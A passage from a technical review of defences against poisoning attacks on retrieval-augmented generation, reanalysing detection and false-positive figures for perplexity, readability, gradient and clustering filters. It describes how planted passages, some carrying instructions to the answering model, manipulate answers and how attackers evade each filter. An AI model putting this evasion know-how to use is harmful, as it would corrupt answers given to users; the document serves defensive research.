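The false-positive rates also conflict with one another. RAGuard removes a passage if any one of its rules applies, so adding a rule can never reduce the number of passages removed. Yet on Natural Questions the split filter removed 4.3% of legitimate passages alone and only 2.8% with the similarity rule added. A version with only the difference and similarity rules removed 40.0%. These figures cannot all be right unless the thresholds or the retrieved passages changed between runs. The detection rates on MS MARCO have the same problem. The split filter alone caught 65.0%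 of adversarial passages and the similarity rule alone caught 20.2%, so together they could catch at most 85.2%, yet Cheng and colleagues report 92.4% for the full system. They report 94.1% for the version with only the difference and similarity rules, which should catch no more than the full system.

PoisonedRAG is also a favourable test for this defence. Cheng and colleagues assumed an attacker with full access to the retriever, who can use gradients to optimise the front of each passage while a language model writes the rest. The optimised half is then much less natural than the other, and the difference score detects that gap.

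Cheng and colleagues also tried passages written by GPT-4 and passages that people had rewritten to resemble legitimate text. The full system caught 92% to 96% of the GPT-4 passages and 98% to 99% of the rewritten ones. Each passage should be about equally fluent throughout, so the similarity rule may have caught many of them. They did not test the split filter alone on these passages, or test any attack that optimises for retrieval under a fluency constraint.

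*SilentRetrieval* provides some evidence on such an attack. It tested a simplified "RAGuard-style" detector and one based on statistical distance. They caught between 31.6% and 34.2% of its passages, about four times the rate for whole-passage perplexity, but still missed about two thirds. The simplified detector is only loosely comparable to RAGuard, because *SilentRetrieval* classes both of the detectors it tested as learned, whereas RAGuard involves no training.

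Burstiness usually means how much perplexity varies within a text. Zhang and colleagues found that a burstiness detector caught almost none of the adversarial passages, so they used average perplexity instead. Adversarial decoding and BEAST choose likely tokens throughout, so their text may have no section that is much less predictable than the rest. If so, comparing the perplexity of a passage's two halves would probably fail too.

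### Flagging text that is too predictable

If adversarial passages have lower perplexity than real ones, a defender could reverse the filter and remove the passages with the lowest perplexity. Reversing the filter changes its AUC to one minus the original value, which would give 0.803 for DEJA on FiQA and 0.77 for ADMIT, but only 0.452 for DEJA on Natural Questions and 0.240 on HotpotQA. The defender would need to know in advance which direction suits the collection and the attack.

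A filter with an AUC of 0.8 may also miss most adversarial passages unless it removes many legitimate ones. If the adversarial and legitimate scores followed bell curves of equal width, the filter would catch about 13% of adversarial passages while removing 1% of legitimate ones, or about a third while removing 5%. The actual distributions have different shapes, so these figures are only a guide.

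*Beyond Explicit Refusals* argues that a reversed filter on FiQA would remove the most reliable legitimate passages, but it did not test whether predictable passages are more reliable. Some of the passages removed would probably be standard definitions, legal notices or text that an honest writer produced with a language model. Removing the passages with the highest and lowest perplexity would still miss DEJA's passages on Natural Questions, which fall in the middle of the range. An attacker can probably raise a passage's perplexity more easily than lower it, since unusual wording is easy to add.

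### The scoring model and the collection

The choice of scoring model affects the threshold more than the ranking of passages, so an operator who changes models must set a new threshold. *SilentRetrieval* reports a correlation of 0.84 between GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B, which rank passages similarly, but Llama's perplexities are lower. Legitimate Natural Questions passages average 28.4 under GPT-2 and 22.7 under Llama, and the attack's passages average 32.4 and 26.1.

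This agreement also limits what a defender can gain by keeping the scoring model secret. Only 8.7% of the passages that met *SilentRetrieval*'s limit under GPT-2 failed the corresponding limit under Llama. The detection rate in the test with a threshold of 50 was also 8.7%, so both figures may come from the same measurement.

A larger scoring model is not necessarily better. Cheng and colleagues suggest in RAGuard that more parameters help, but their comparison of three models does not support this. On Natural Questions, the system missed 3.8% of PoisonedRAG's passages with GPT-2, 4.9% with a model of 560 million parameters and 6.6% with one of 1.3 billion. The 1.3-billion-parameter model also produced the fewest false positives (2.5%), so part of the difference may come from how strict the threshold was in practice for each model.

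The collection matters more, as the same attack and scoring model gave an AUC of 0.760 on HotpotQA and 0.197 on FiQA. HotpotQA consists of Wikipedia text, which is common in language models' training data and therefore easy for them to predict. Financial text may be less common in that data, so a model-written passage can be more predictable than the genuine passages around it. A threshold that works on Wikipedia may then catch no adversarial passages in a financial collection and still remove legitimate text. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* reports that standard high-perplexity filters miss every DEJA passage on FiQA.

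An operator can avoid part of this problem by using the system's own documents to set the threshold, as RAGuard does. Even then, a random sample of those documents may not resemble the passages that queries retrieve. With no attack, RAGuard removed 2.5% of legitimate passages on MS MARCO and 6.3% on HotpotQA, even though it used the same percentiles for both. In a collection that mixes formal reports with forum posts, a single threshold would probably remove more of the posts, whether or not anyone had tampered with them.

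## Readability judged by language models and by people

Text with low perplexity may still be nonsense, so a defender can have a language model judge whether each passage makes sense. Such filters catch most planted passages when the attacker has only kept perplexity low, but they do much worse when the attacker has optimised for readability. The few studies with human readers suggest that people also miss most fluent planted passages.

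### Six yes-or-no questions

In the 2024 version of their work, Zhang and colleagues built a readability filter by asking both GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B three questions about each passage: is it meaningless, is it unintelligible, and is it gibberish? Each "no" earns the passage one point, so scores run from 0 to 6. The defender removes every passage that scores below a chosen minimum.

They tried the filter on passages from their trigger-word test. The table shows the share it removed at each setting, for passages built with the wider beam:

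| Minimum score | Real passages | Fluency only, GPT-2 | Fluency only, Llama | Fluency and readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 100% | 90% | 0% |
| 2 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 3 | 2% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 4 | 6% | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| 5 | 9% | 100% | 100% | 40% |
| 6 | 16% | 100% | 100% | 70% |

Every fluency-only passage decoded with GPT-2 scored zero, meaning it failed both models' checks on all three questions. Using the larger Llama model to propose the words barely helped. The readable passages therefore passed because of the readability score that guided their generation rather than a better language model.

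Catching 70% of the readable adversarial passages meant removing 16% of the legitimate passages, or about 1.4 million of the 8.8 million in MS MARCO. If those losses were spread evenly across the collection, a query with ten legitimate results would lose at least one 83% of the time. The other 30% of the adversarial passages had a perfect score, so no setting of this filter could catch them. These figures are rough because the test had only one passage for each of ten triggers.

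During generation, the attack used one of the filter's six checks, which prompts Llama-3.1-8B to judge whether the text is unintelligible. A defender might do better with a model and questions that the attacker hadn't used, but probably only modestly, since the passages also did well on the other five checks, three of which used GPT-4o.

The any-query test used 500 passages, so its rates are more precise. At a minimum score of 3, the filter caught 74% of the fluency-only passages and 7% of the readable ones. These rates rose to 95% and 57% at a minimum of 5, and to 97% and 72% at 6. The fluency-only passages were harder to catch here than in the trigger test, perhaps because trigger passages repeat one name until the text is obviously nonsense.

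For the readable any-query passages, the rates at the different settings give an AUC of about 0.79, so the filter can partly distinguish them from real text. But it is weakest at the settings a defender most needs, which remove few real passages. The setting that removed 2% of real passages let through 93% of the planted ones.

### A rating from 0 to 5

For the 2026 version, Zhang and colleagues replaced the six questions with a single request for GPT-4o to rate a passage's readability from 0 to 5. The filter removes anything below 2, a cutoff they chose because 97% of MS MARCO passages reach it. The remaining 3% is still about 264,000 passages.

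The readability filter caught 81.8% of the passages from BEAST, the beam search that only keeps perplexity low, and none of those from adversarial decoding. The perplexity filter caught 40.0% of the BEAST passages and 13.3% of those from adversarial decoding. A defender who used both filters would catch at least 81.8% and 13.3%, respectively, but would also get both sets of false positives.

It is unclear how many passages these rates are based on. A rate of 81.8% could mean that the filter caught 9 of 11 passages, or 18 of 22. If the filter saw only 11 passages from adversarial decoding and caught none, its true detection rate for such passages could still be as high as 24%.

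### How close the attack comes to the cutoff

During the search, a draft gains nothing from a readability score above 0.05. To find out how readable text with that score is, Zhang and colleagues took 20 ordinary prompts and generated one text per prompt at each of seven target scores. GPT-4o and three student volunteers then rated the texts from 0 to 5. The students saw the texts in random order, without the scores.

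| Readability score | Mean rating from GPT-4o | Mean rating from people |
|---|---|---|
| −0.15 | 0.30 | 1.55 |
| −0.05 | 1.05 | 2.50 |
| 0.00 | 1.70 | 3.32 |
| 0.05 | 2.10 | 3.92 |
| 0.10 | 2.80 | 4.18 |
| 0.15 | 3.55 | 4.22 |

At 0.05, where the attack stops optimizing, GPT-4o's average rating is only 0.1 points above the cutoff of 2. If GPT-4o gave whole-number ratings, the published variance of 0.41 and this average imply that one to three of the 20 ratings were below 2 and 15 to 17 were below 3. A cutoff of 2 would then catch 5–15% of such texts, and a cutoff of 3 would catch 75–85%.

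These texts were not attack passages. Attack passages begin with a readable payload and may score above 0.05, so the filter might catch fewer of them. Even so, a cutoff of 3 looks like a serious obstacle to the attack as published. The share of real passages it would remove is unknown, because Zhang and colleagues report that figure only for a cutoff of 2. The closest comparison is the 2024 filter, which removed 9% of real text at the setting that caught 40% of the readable trigger passages, and 16% at the setting that caught 70%.

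An attacker who expected the stricter filter could raise the cap. At a score of 0.15, by the same arithmetic, at most one of the 20 texts would fall below 3. But a higher cap trades more similarity for readability, and no experiment has measured how much the retrieval rate would drop. The reported retrieval rates for adversarial decoding therefore apply to text that GPT-4o rates as barely acceptable.

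People gave higher readability ratings than GPT-4o at every level, and their ratings hardly rose beyond the 0.05 level. Part of the gap may come from the instructions, because Zhang and colleagues told the students to ignore whether a text was complete, while GPT-4o may have marked texts down for stopping mid-sentence.

The student ratings show that the score correlates with what people find readable, but not whether people would notice a planted passage. The students saw no real passages for comparison, and nobody asked them whether the passages seemed suspicious. A readable passage can still be easy to spot. For example, the passages that promote an opinion about a brand open with an instruction to the answering model, and a moderator who understood that instruction could delete the passage because of it.

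### Asking a model whether a text is planted

Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini whether a document contained adversarial content, and listed warning signs such as embedded commands, garbled text and deliberately misleading statements. The documents came from their single-fact tests on BioASQ, the biomedical collection, and included some produced by their own attack, MIRAGE, in which a language model rewrites a genuine document around an altered fact.

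| Attack | Share caught |
|---|---|
| 2023 token search | 86.4% |
| Open instructions to the answering model | 27.6% |
| MIRAGE | 2.6% |
| PoisonedRAG, with questions in front | 1.1% |
| PARADOX, another model-written attack | 0.6% |

The detector answered "no" to almost every document and raised no false alarms. Its overall accuracy on MIRAGE was 51.3%, which Chen and colleagues liken to random guessing, but random guessing would flag half of the genuine documents. A defender could probably catch more adversarial passages by lowering the probability of "yes" at which a document is flagged. That would cause false alarms, and nobody has measured how many.

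MIRAGE's careful prose gave it no advantage here. The detector flagged even fewer documents when questions were placed in front of the text, although a person would notice the odd opening at once. It also missed nearly three quarters of the documents that contained open instructions, even though embedded commands were on its list. It mainly recognised garbled text. It may find nothing to flag in a well-written document with one altered figure, because it reads each document alone and has no correct version to compare it with.

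*SilentRetrieval* used GPT-4 as a filter, which caught 14.2% of the paper's own passages, 24.6% of those from the fluent version of GASLITE, 71.4% from PoisonedRAG and 89.3% from the 2023 attack. The rate for PoisonedRAG was only 1.1% in the MIRAGE test, but the two tests appear to have used different versions of the attack. The PoisonedRAG passages in *SilentRetrieval* had a mean perplexity of 413, which suggests that they contained gradient-optimised text, while Chen and colleagues used the version that copies questions in plain language.

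*SilentRetrieval* doesn't report how many legitimate passages GPT-4 flagged, so the 14.2% flag rate for planted passages is hard to interpret. If GPT-4 also flagged 14% of legitimate passages, it could not distinguish the two. If it flagged 1%, a planted passage would be about 14 times as likely to be flagged as a legitimate one.

Chen and colleagues also had GPT-5 mini rank documents from seven attacks from most suspicious (1) to least suspicious (7), without telling it which attack had produced each one. In the single-fact tests, MIRAGE averaged between 5.5 and 5.8 and the token search between 2.3 and 3.2. PoisonedRAG averaged slightly higher than MIRAGE on the biomedical documents, and PARADOX averaged higher on both biomedical documents and news. The ranking included no genuine documents, so it cannot show whether any attack's text looks normal. Chen and colleagues nevertheless describe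 MIRAGE's text as indistinguishable from benign content to both human and automated auditors, although their human annotators judged the system's answers, not the documents.

### Ten readers and 600 documents

*SilentRetrieval* reports the largest study of human readers. Ten annotators with experience in language-processing research read 600 documents in random order, 150 of them genuine and 150 from each of three attacks. They rated each document from 1 to 5 for fluency, coherence, factual plausibility and suspiciousness. The study counted a document as flagged if its combined suspiciousness rating was at least 4.

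| Documents | Fluency | Coherence | Plausibility | Suspiciousness | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 4.52 | 4.41 | 4.38 | 1.42 | 7.3% |
| *SilentRetrieval* | 4.03 | 3.84 | 3.71 | 1.94 | 14.7% |
| PoisonedRAG | 2.83 | 2.96 | 3.12 | 3.58 | 56.7% |
| 2023 attack | 1.87 | 2.14 | 2.31 | 4.24 | 83.3% |

Readers flagged most of the gibberish and few of the fluent passages. The percentages correspond to 22 flagged *SilentRetrieval* documents and 11 genuine ones. A significance test on those counts gives a *p*-value of about 0.064, just above the conventional 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. If readers were equally likely to flag both kinds, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 6% of the time.

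A non-significant result doesn't prove that the two kinds of text are indistinguishable, as *SilentRetrieval* itself warns. With 150 documents in each group, the data are consistent with a true difference anywhere from roughly zero to about 15 percentage points. If the true flagging rates match those observed, with planted passages flagged twice as often, a study of this size would fail to reach significance about half the time. A good chance of detecting that difference would require around 300 documents in each group.

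The average ratings are better evidence than the flags, because a flag doesn't distinguish a rating of 1 from a 3. The two groups' average suspiciousness ratings differ by 0.52 points. The study doesn't report how widely the ratings varied, but a five-point scale limits how much they can. Even with the widest spread these averages allow, the gap would be about three times its standard error, and the gaps in the other three ratings would all exceed 2.7 standard errors. Readers noticed a difference on average, but it rarely made them suspicious enough to flag a document.

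Such a weak signal is of little use to a moderator. If 1% of incoming documents were planted and reviewers flagged documents at the study's rates, only about 2% of the flagged documents would be planted.

The setting may have biased the results in either direction. These annotators were probably more alert than ordinary users, but half of what they read came from the two less fluent attacks, which may have made the *SilentRetrieval* passages look better by contrast. The ratings also cover only how the text reads, so a well-written false claim counts as plausible if it sounds like a fact.

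### Would an editor let it through?

*SilentRetrieval* includes a smaller study with a task closer to a moderator's decision. Three volunteers who had edited Wikipedia judged whether each of 150 planted passages was likely to survive the review that new pages receive. The passages, 50 from each of the same three attacks, were formatted as Wikipedia paragraphs.

The volunteers expected 78% of the *SilentRetrieval* passages to survive review, compared with 34% for PoisonedRAG and 12% for the 2023 attack. With 50 passages per attack, the 78% has a margin of error of about 11 points. The study included no genuine paragraphs, so it can't show whether 78% is close to the rate for honest contributions. The 12% is surprisingly high for text that is mostly gibberish, which suggests that the volunteers had a low opinion of the review process or were lenient themselves.

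In a real review, Wikipedia's patrollers can check the paragraph's sources, the account's history and the rest of the page, and other editors can remove the text later. The study tested none of this, and *SilentRetrieval* presents the result only as evidence of how plausible the passages seem.

### Why earlier attacks lost so much more

Older research suggests that requiring natural wording should make attacks much less effective. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) examined attacks on text classifiers, such as a model that decides whether a film review is positive. The attacks replace words with supposed synonyms until the classifier changes its answer. The replacements are meant to preserve the meaning, so that a reader would still give the original label.

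Crowd workers often disagreed that the changes preserved the meaning. They gave the two attacks average ratings of 3.28 and 2.70 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 4 meant agreeing that the meaning was preserved. When they saw single sentences from film reviews and had to guess whether a computer had altered them, they were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for chance.

Morris and colleagues then tightened the rules for one of the attacks, TextFooler. Each replacement word had to be much closer in meaning to the original, the sentence's embedding had to stay nearly the same, and a grammar checker had to find no new errors. Readers' guesses dropped to 58.8% accuracy. Across five datasets, the attack's success rate fell by 71 to 88 percentage points, from 85–95% to 5–15%.

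Zhang and colleagues cite this result as a drop of over 70% for attacks that must be grammatical and preserve meaning. Almost all of the loss came from the rules about meaning, as Morris and colleagues found by removing one rule at a time:

| Rules applied | Success rate across five datasets |
|---|---|
| All three | 5–14% |
| Without the grammar check | 6–15% |
| Without the sentence-similarity rule | 23–45% |
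| Without the word-similarity rule | 53–87% |

Requiring correct grammar reduced the attack's success by less than two percentage points on every dataset. It fell more when the passage also had to keep the original text's meaning.

An attacker who plants a passage for retrieval usually has no original meaning to preserve. The passage can say anything, as long as its embedding is close to the target queries and it carries the payload, so the attacker can choose among many natural texts instead of a few synonyms for each word. This would explain why fluency rules have reduced the success of retrieval attacks far less than the rules in the 2020 study reduced TextFooler's. The attacker has fewer texts to choose from when one passage must match many unrelated queries.

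The 2020 study also has a better design for testing readers. Its workers saw equal numbers of real and altered texts and had to label each one as real or altered, which directly measures how well people can tell them apart. They labelled 57% of TextFooler's original output as altered, but also 18.6% of the unaltered sentences. No study has yet run the same test on readable adversarial passages and genuine ones.

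## Tests of detectors that do not measure fluency

A passage can read well and still show signs that someone optimised it for a retriever. Its match with the query may depend on a few odd words, it may contain the query itself, or its embedding may be unusual. Detectors that look for these signs catch some readable passages that perplexity filters miss. A passage that ranks highly simply because it is on topic gives them much less to detect.

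### Checking the words that matter most

Perplexity gives every token in a passage equal weight. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP*, check only the tokens that contribute most to the passage's similarity with the query. For each retrieved passage $p$, GMTP computes

$$g_t = \lVert \nabla_{e_t}\, \text{sim}(q,p) \rVert,$$

where $e_t$ is the retriever's vector for token $t$. A large value means that a small change to that token would change the similarity a great deal. GMTP selects up to ten tokens with the largest values, leaving out any below the passage's average.

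GMTP then hides each selected token and uses BERT, which predicts missing words from the text on both sides, to estimate the probability of the original token. The passage's score is the average of the five lowest probabilities. GMTP removes the passage if this score is less than a tenth of the average for 1,000 passages known to be relevant. On Natural Questions with DPR, relevant passages averaged 22.5%, so the threshold was 2.25%.

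Kim and colleagues compared GMTP with a GPT-2 perplexity filter with a threshold of 200 and with a filter that removes passages with long vectors. The table shows the share of retrieved adversarial passages that each method removed, given as a range across Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO. The PoisonedRAG passages contained 30 gradient-optimised tokens.

| Attack and retriever | GMTP | Perplexity | Vector length |
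|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, DPR | 99.9–100% | 99.6–100% | 0.1–1.9% |
| PoisonedRAG, Contriever | 98.7–99.4% | 99.8–100% | 100% |
| Adversarial decoding, DPR | 100% | 21.0–61.7% | −2.3–0% |
| Adversarial decoding, Contriever | 96.7–100% | 2.1–86.7% | 95.3–100% |

GMTP caught the fluent passages about as reliably as the gibberish. Their scores averaged below 0.6%, compared with 14% to 32% for relevant passages. Kim and colleagues suggest that the attack has to use some improbable words to reach the required similarity. Another possible reason is that adversarial decoding picks each token using only the text before it, while BERT also uses the text after it. False statements may also lower the scores. One test passage includes the words "iPhone was created by Steven Spielberg", which is grammatical but unlikely.

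The detection rates for adversarial decoding are less certain than they look, because they come from only five passages, all aimed at one trigger word, "iPhone". Kim and colleagues counted each retrieval of a passage separately. On HotpotQA with Contriever, 200 queries retrieved the five passages 215 times, and GMTP missed about seven of these retrievals.

GMTP removed between 2.3% and 5.1% of legitimate passages, but search quality fell by a larger percentage. Kim and colleagues measured search quality with nDCG, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when relevant passages rank near the top. With no attack, GMTP lowered Contriever's score by 9% on Natural Questions, 16% on HotpotQA and 29% on MS MARCO. Removing 5% of passages at random would lower the score by only about 5%, so the filter probably removes relevant passages more often than others. A relevant passage may contain the rare name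 or number that answers the question, and BERT would likely give that word a low probability.

An attacker can also evade GMTP by optimising less. Kim and colleagues reduced the number of optimised tokens in 1,000 PoisonedRAG passages, each of which also contained ordinary prose supporting a false answer. These are the results for DPR on Natural Questions:

| Optimised tokens | Passages retrieved | Share removed by GMTP | Passages left |
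|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 282 | 50.4% | about 140 |
| 5 | 571 | 96.3% | about 21 |
| 10 | 678 | 99.9% | about 1 |
| 30 | 773 | 100% | 0 |

When passages had one optimised token, the retriever returned far fewer of them, but many more got past the filter. Many still ranked highly because their prose was already close to the question. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that GMTP may perform poorly on passages written without any optimisation, but they did not test it on any, which leaves out attacks such as ADMIT and MIRAGE, in which a language model writes the whole text. *SilentRetrieval* might also leave a weaker trace than adversarial decoding, since it edits a genuine passage that already ranks first. Kim and colleagues also did not test an attacker who adds BERT's probabilities to the objective, as earlier attackers had done with perplexity.

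### Searching for the query

Jung and colleagues' filter is meant to catch passages that copy the target query, as PoisonedRAG's do. It slides a window the length of the query along each retrieved passage and compares the characters inside it with the query. It removes the passage if the best match scores above 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.

They tested this on PoisonedRAG, on their own attack, CamoDocs, which leaves the query out, and on CorruptRAG, which plants one short passage presenting the false answer as updated information. The table gives answer-manipulation rates with the filter in place, as a range over three answering models:

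| Questions | PoisonedRAG | CorruptRAG | CamoDocs | CamoDocs with the query added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 7.6–9.0% | 4.1–7.6% | 75.2–78.0% | 7.8–9.4% |
| Natural Questions | 6.6–7.3% | 4.0–5.9% | 39.3–40.4% | 6.1–7.2% |
| MS MARCO | 10.2–11.8% | 8.3–9.5% | 26.1–27.8% | 10.2–11.9% |

With no attack, the filter lowered answer accuracy by at most 0.8 percentage points on HotpotQA and Natural Questions, and by 2.5 to 3.3 points on MS MARCO. The loss may be larger on MS MARCO because its queries are short and web pages often use a common question as a heading.

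An attacker could paraphrase the query to avoid a character match, so Jung and colleagues used a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to look for the query or a close paraphrase. With this detector, paraphrased versions of PoisonedRAG and CorruptRAG changed 8.2% and 6.3% of answers on HotpotQA, while CamoDocs changed 72.9%. The accuracy losses above are for the character-matching filter. A detector that recognises paraphrases would probably remove more of the legitimate pages that contain and answer the same question.

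An attacker who leaves out the query to avoid the filter may succeed less often, as CamoDocs did on Natural Questions and MS MARCO. The loss is smaller for an attack such as ADMIT, whose passages usually rank highly without a query at the start.

### Unusual embeddings

Other detectors examine only a passage's vector. A filter on vector length suits Contriever, where the 2023 attack relied on unusually long vectors. In the tests by Kim and colleagues, it also caught nearly all the fluent adversarial passages on Contriever, so making the passages readable did not hide their long vectors. But the filter lowered the nDCG score on HotpotQA by 37% even without an attack, and it caught almost nothing on DPR. Some of the DPR rates are negative because the filter removed legitimate passages and adversarial ones took their places.

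Attackers can also control the length of a passage's vector. Ben-Tov and Sharif added a penalty for long vectors to GASLITE, and its passages still reached the top ten for 9.6% of queries after a filter on vector length. Attackers gain nothing from longer vectors when the retriever uses cosine similarity, which ignores length.

TrustRAG looks for planted passages that resemble one another. It divides the retrieved passages into two clusters and removes a cluster if its members are too similar (the default threshold is 0.88). It then has the answering model compare the remaining passages with its own knowledge. In a test on HotpotQA with Llama-3.1-8B, PoisonedRAG planted ten passages per question, and TrustRAG held its answer-manipulation rate to 8.2%.

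A single planted passage has no others to form a cluster with. Jung and colleagues found that CorruptRAG changed 30.0% of answers under TrustRAG with one passage per question, but only 8.3% with ten. They also tested CamoDocs, which spreads out its passages' embeddings. Replacing TrustRAG's clustering method with DBSCAN, which looks for dense groups and can leave passages unclustered, raised the share of answers that CamoDocs changed from 29.1% to between 37.0% and 39.3%. CamoDocs tests an attacker who knows the defence, but its passages are far from fluent, so it doesn't show whether an attacker can spread out a set of fluent passages as well. An attacker who plants one fluent passage per query, as *SilentRetrieval* does, may not need to spread out the embeddings.

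TrustRAG also removes a great deal of genuine evidence. Jung and colleagues measured the loss with no attack on HotpotQA and on NeoQA, a set of questions about invented news events that a model cannot answer from memory:

| Questions | Setting | Retrieved documents removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeoQA | No defence | 0% | 29.1% |
| NeoQA | TrustRAG | 91.5% | 5.8% |
| NeoQA | No retrieval | 100% | 3.3% |
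| HotpotQA | No defence | 0% | 49.1% |
| HotpotQA | TrustRAG | 12.8% | 43.7% |
| HotpotQA | No retrieval | 100% | 37.2% |

On NeoQA, TrustRAG removed most of the benefit of retrieval. Changing the similarity threshold did not fix this. Across ten settings, accuracy ranged from 4.3% to 12.6%, and even at a threshold of 0.99 TrustRAG removed 64% of the documents. Few genuine news articles are that similar, so the comparison with the model's own knowledge may account for much of the loss. That knowledge does not include the invented events, so it cannot be used to confirm articles about them.

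The loss on HotpotQA is smaller partly because the model can answer many of its questions unaided. The size of the loss also depends on the system. Kim and colleagues retrieved ten passages instead of five and used an older answering model, Llama-2-7B. In their HotpotQA test with Contriever, TrustRAG lowered accuracy from 42.0% to 25.0%.

A defender can instead remove the passages that least resemble the others. Jung and colleagues used Isolation Forest, a standard method for finding outliers, to discard the two passages with the most unusual embeddings from each query's five results. The filter removes two passages from every query, so even a system with no planted passages loses 40% of what it retrieves. PoisonedRAG still changed 58.7% to 68.8% of answers. When most of the retrieved passages are planted, the outliers may be the genuine ones. CorruptRAG, which uses a single short passage,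 changed 19.0% to 56.7% of answers.

*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE, a detector that looks for passages that lead the answering model to the same answer. TRACE uses the model's gradients to find the words in each passage that most affect the start of an answer. If the same influential words recur in several passages, it checks them a second time and may flag the query's results as poisoned. At a balanced setting, TRACE detected about 88% of PoisonedRAG attacks and raised false alarms on 13% of clean queries.

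TRACE can mistake genuine passages that agree with one another for planted ones. Its false-alarm rate rose to 39% on 17 sets of results in which at least three genuine passages supported the correct answer. It also depends on several planted passages repeating one claim, so it would probably miss a single planted passage. The PoisonedRAG test gives no evidence on such an attack.

### Disturbing the match

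RAGMask tests whether a passage's similarity to the query depends on a few words. It hides one short run of tokens at a time and deletes the run if hiding it lowers the similarity by more than a set tolerance. It then reranks the passages using the remaining text.

RAGPart splits every document into fragments, five in the main tests, and embeds each fragment separately. It then averages the embeddings of every group of three fragments, which gives ten averaged embeddings per document. Each of the ten goes into a separate index, and the system returns the documents that appear most often across the ten searches. The method assumes that most fragments resemble the whole document in meaning and that optimised text fills only a few of them.

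*RAGPart & RAGMask* calculates when the vote should succeed, assuming that one affected fragment in a group is too diluted to matter but two are not. If optimised text occupies two of the five fragments, only three of the ten groups contain both, so the clean versions win. If it occupies three fragments, seven groups contain at least two, and the guarantee fails. A passage written throughout to match the query could therefore defeat the vote.

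The paper tested both defences on gibberish and on a fluent attack of its own, AdvRAGgen. For this attack, a language model learns to paraphrase an irrelevant document so that a chosen query retrieves it. Its training rewards similarity to the query and to the original document, and penalises copying the query. The paraphrases had a mean GPT-2 perplexity of 74 on Natural Questions, compared with 143 for the unaltered documents. The table gives the results on Natural Questions, with the rates in each cell for no defence, RAGPart and RAGMask:

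| Retriever | Queries that retrieved a planted document | Queries that retrieved a relevant document, no attack |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 91% / 6% / 8% | 78% / 54% / 69% |
| ANCE | 79% / 3% / 8% | 55% / 18% / 35% |
| Multilingual E5 | 81% / 7% / 4% | 94% / 76% / 80% |
| GTE | 70% / 5% / 7% | 69% / 49% / 59% |

RAGPart and RAGMask both stopped most of the fluent attack, but they also kept many relevant documents from being retrieved. The retrieval rate for relevant documents fell by 18 to 37 percentage points with RAGPart and by 9 to 20 with RAGMask. The RAGMask figures come from two configurations, one that masked ten tokens at a time in the tests with an attack and one that masked a single token at a time in the tests without an attack.

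A better balance between blocking attacks and preserving retrieval may be possible. In a separate test on financial questions, hiding 25 tokens at a time with a tolerance of 0.05 reduced AdvRAGgen's success from 95% to 9%, while the share of queries that retrieved a relevant document fell only from 74% to 71%. However, with a tolerance of 0.5, the attack succeeded 57% of the time at every mask length, and retrieval stayed at 74%. A tolerance that large should leave nearly all the text in place, so the attack should have succeeded about as often as with no defence. Its success rate without the defence in this test may therefore have been closer to 57% than 95%.

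The experiment also made the defender's task easier because the planted documents were unrelated to the queries. Once RAGMask deletes the words that create the match, little remains to make such a document rank highly. The paper acknowledges that neither method can stop a false document that is genuinely about the query, such as one that names the wrong capital of France, because a retriever cannot detect that it is false. The paper argues that an attacker who knew about RAGPart would need fragments with unusually long vectors, which a filter on vector length could catch, but it does not test such an attack.

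Yin, Qi and Cheng (2026), in *ProGRank*, disturb the retriever as well as the passage. They compute the similarity score many times, usually 20, while randomly switching off parts of the encoder and hiding about 10% of the passage's tokens. Each time, they record the gradient of the score with respect to the parameters of one small layer. If the passage matches the query through a few fragile features, those features will be present in some runs and missing in others, and the gradients should disagree. One of ProGRank's two measures of this is

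$$\text{Rep} = \frac{\left\lVert \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} g_r \right\rVert}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} \lVert g_r \rVert^2}},$$

where $g_r$ is the gradient in run $r$ and $R$ is the number of runs. The value is 1 if all the gradients are identical and 0 if they cancel out. Two perpendicular gradients of equal length give 0.71. The second measure captures how far the least stable runs stray from the average. ProGRank turns both into penalties on the passage's similarity score, and applies them most strongly to high-ranking passages.

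Yin and colleagues tested three attacks that use gradients to optimise tokens: PoisonedRAG, Joint-GCG and LIAR-RAG, which alternates between optimising for the retriever and for the answering model. Without a defence, the attacks changed an average of 76% to 91% of answers, depending on the dataset, as judged by a language model. The ProGRank defence reduced that share to zero on all three datasets, while the GMTP defence reduced it to between 2% and 9%. But the retriever searched only 50 legitimate passages per query, and ProGRank lowered answer quality on clean HotpotQA questions by about 31%.

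None of the three attacks limits perplexity, so the results do not show whether ProGRank can detect fluent passages. A passage that discusses the query's subject throughout may match the query through many words, in which case hiding a few of them would barely change the match. Yin and colleagues say they do not assume that every planted passage is unstable.

Attacks designed to evade ProGRank changed only 1.6% to 3.4% of answers on average. The paper does not describe how these attacks were built, so the low rates could reflect weak attacks as easily as a strong defence.

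## Evidence from complete retrieval systems and real deployments

Most of the experiments so far indexed the planted passage whole, ran one search and gave the top results to a language model. Many working systems split documents into chunks before embedding them, combine dense retrieval with word matching, and reorder the first results with a reranker, a slower model that reads the query and each passage together. A planted passage has to get through each of these steps to affect an answer, and the attacker may not know which steps a system uses.

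### Chunks and rerankers

Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, ran three existing attacks through a plain retriever, then through a system that also splits and reranks. They compared these with an attack of their own, CRCP. The table gives answer-manipulation rates, as a range over three datasets and six answering models:

| Attack | Retriever only | Chunking, retrieval and reranking |
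|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, query in front | 84–93% | 12–17% |
| PARADOX | 85–94% | 14–24% |
| Joint-GCG | 88–96% | 27–37% |
| CRCP | 90–96% | 89–96% |

A chunk boundary can separate the words that match the query from the rest of the passage. To measure the damage, Nie and colleagues divided the similarity of a document's best chunk by that of the whole document:

$$\text{retention} = \frac{\max_{c}\, \text{sim}(q,c)}{\text{sim}(q,D)},$$

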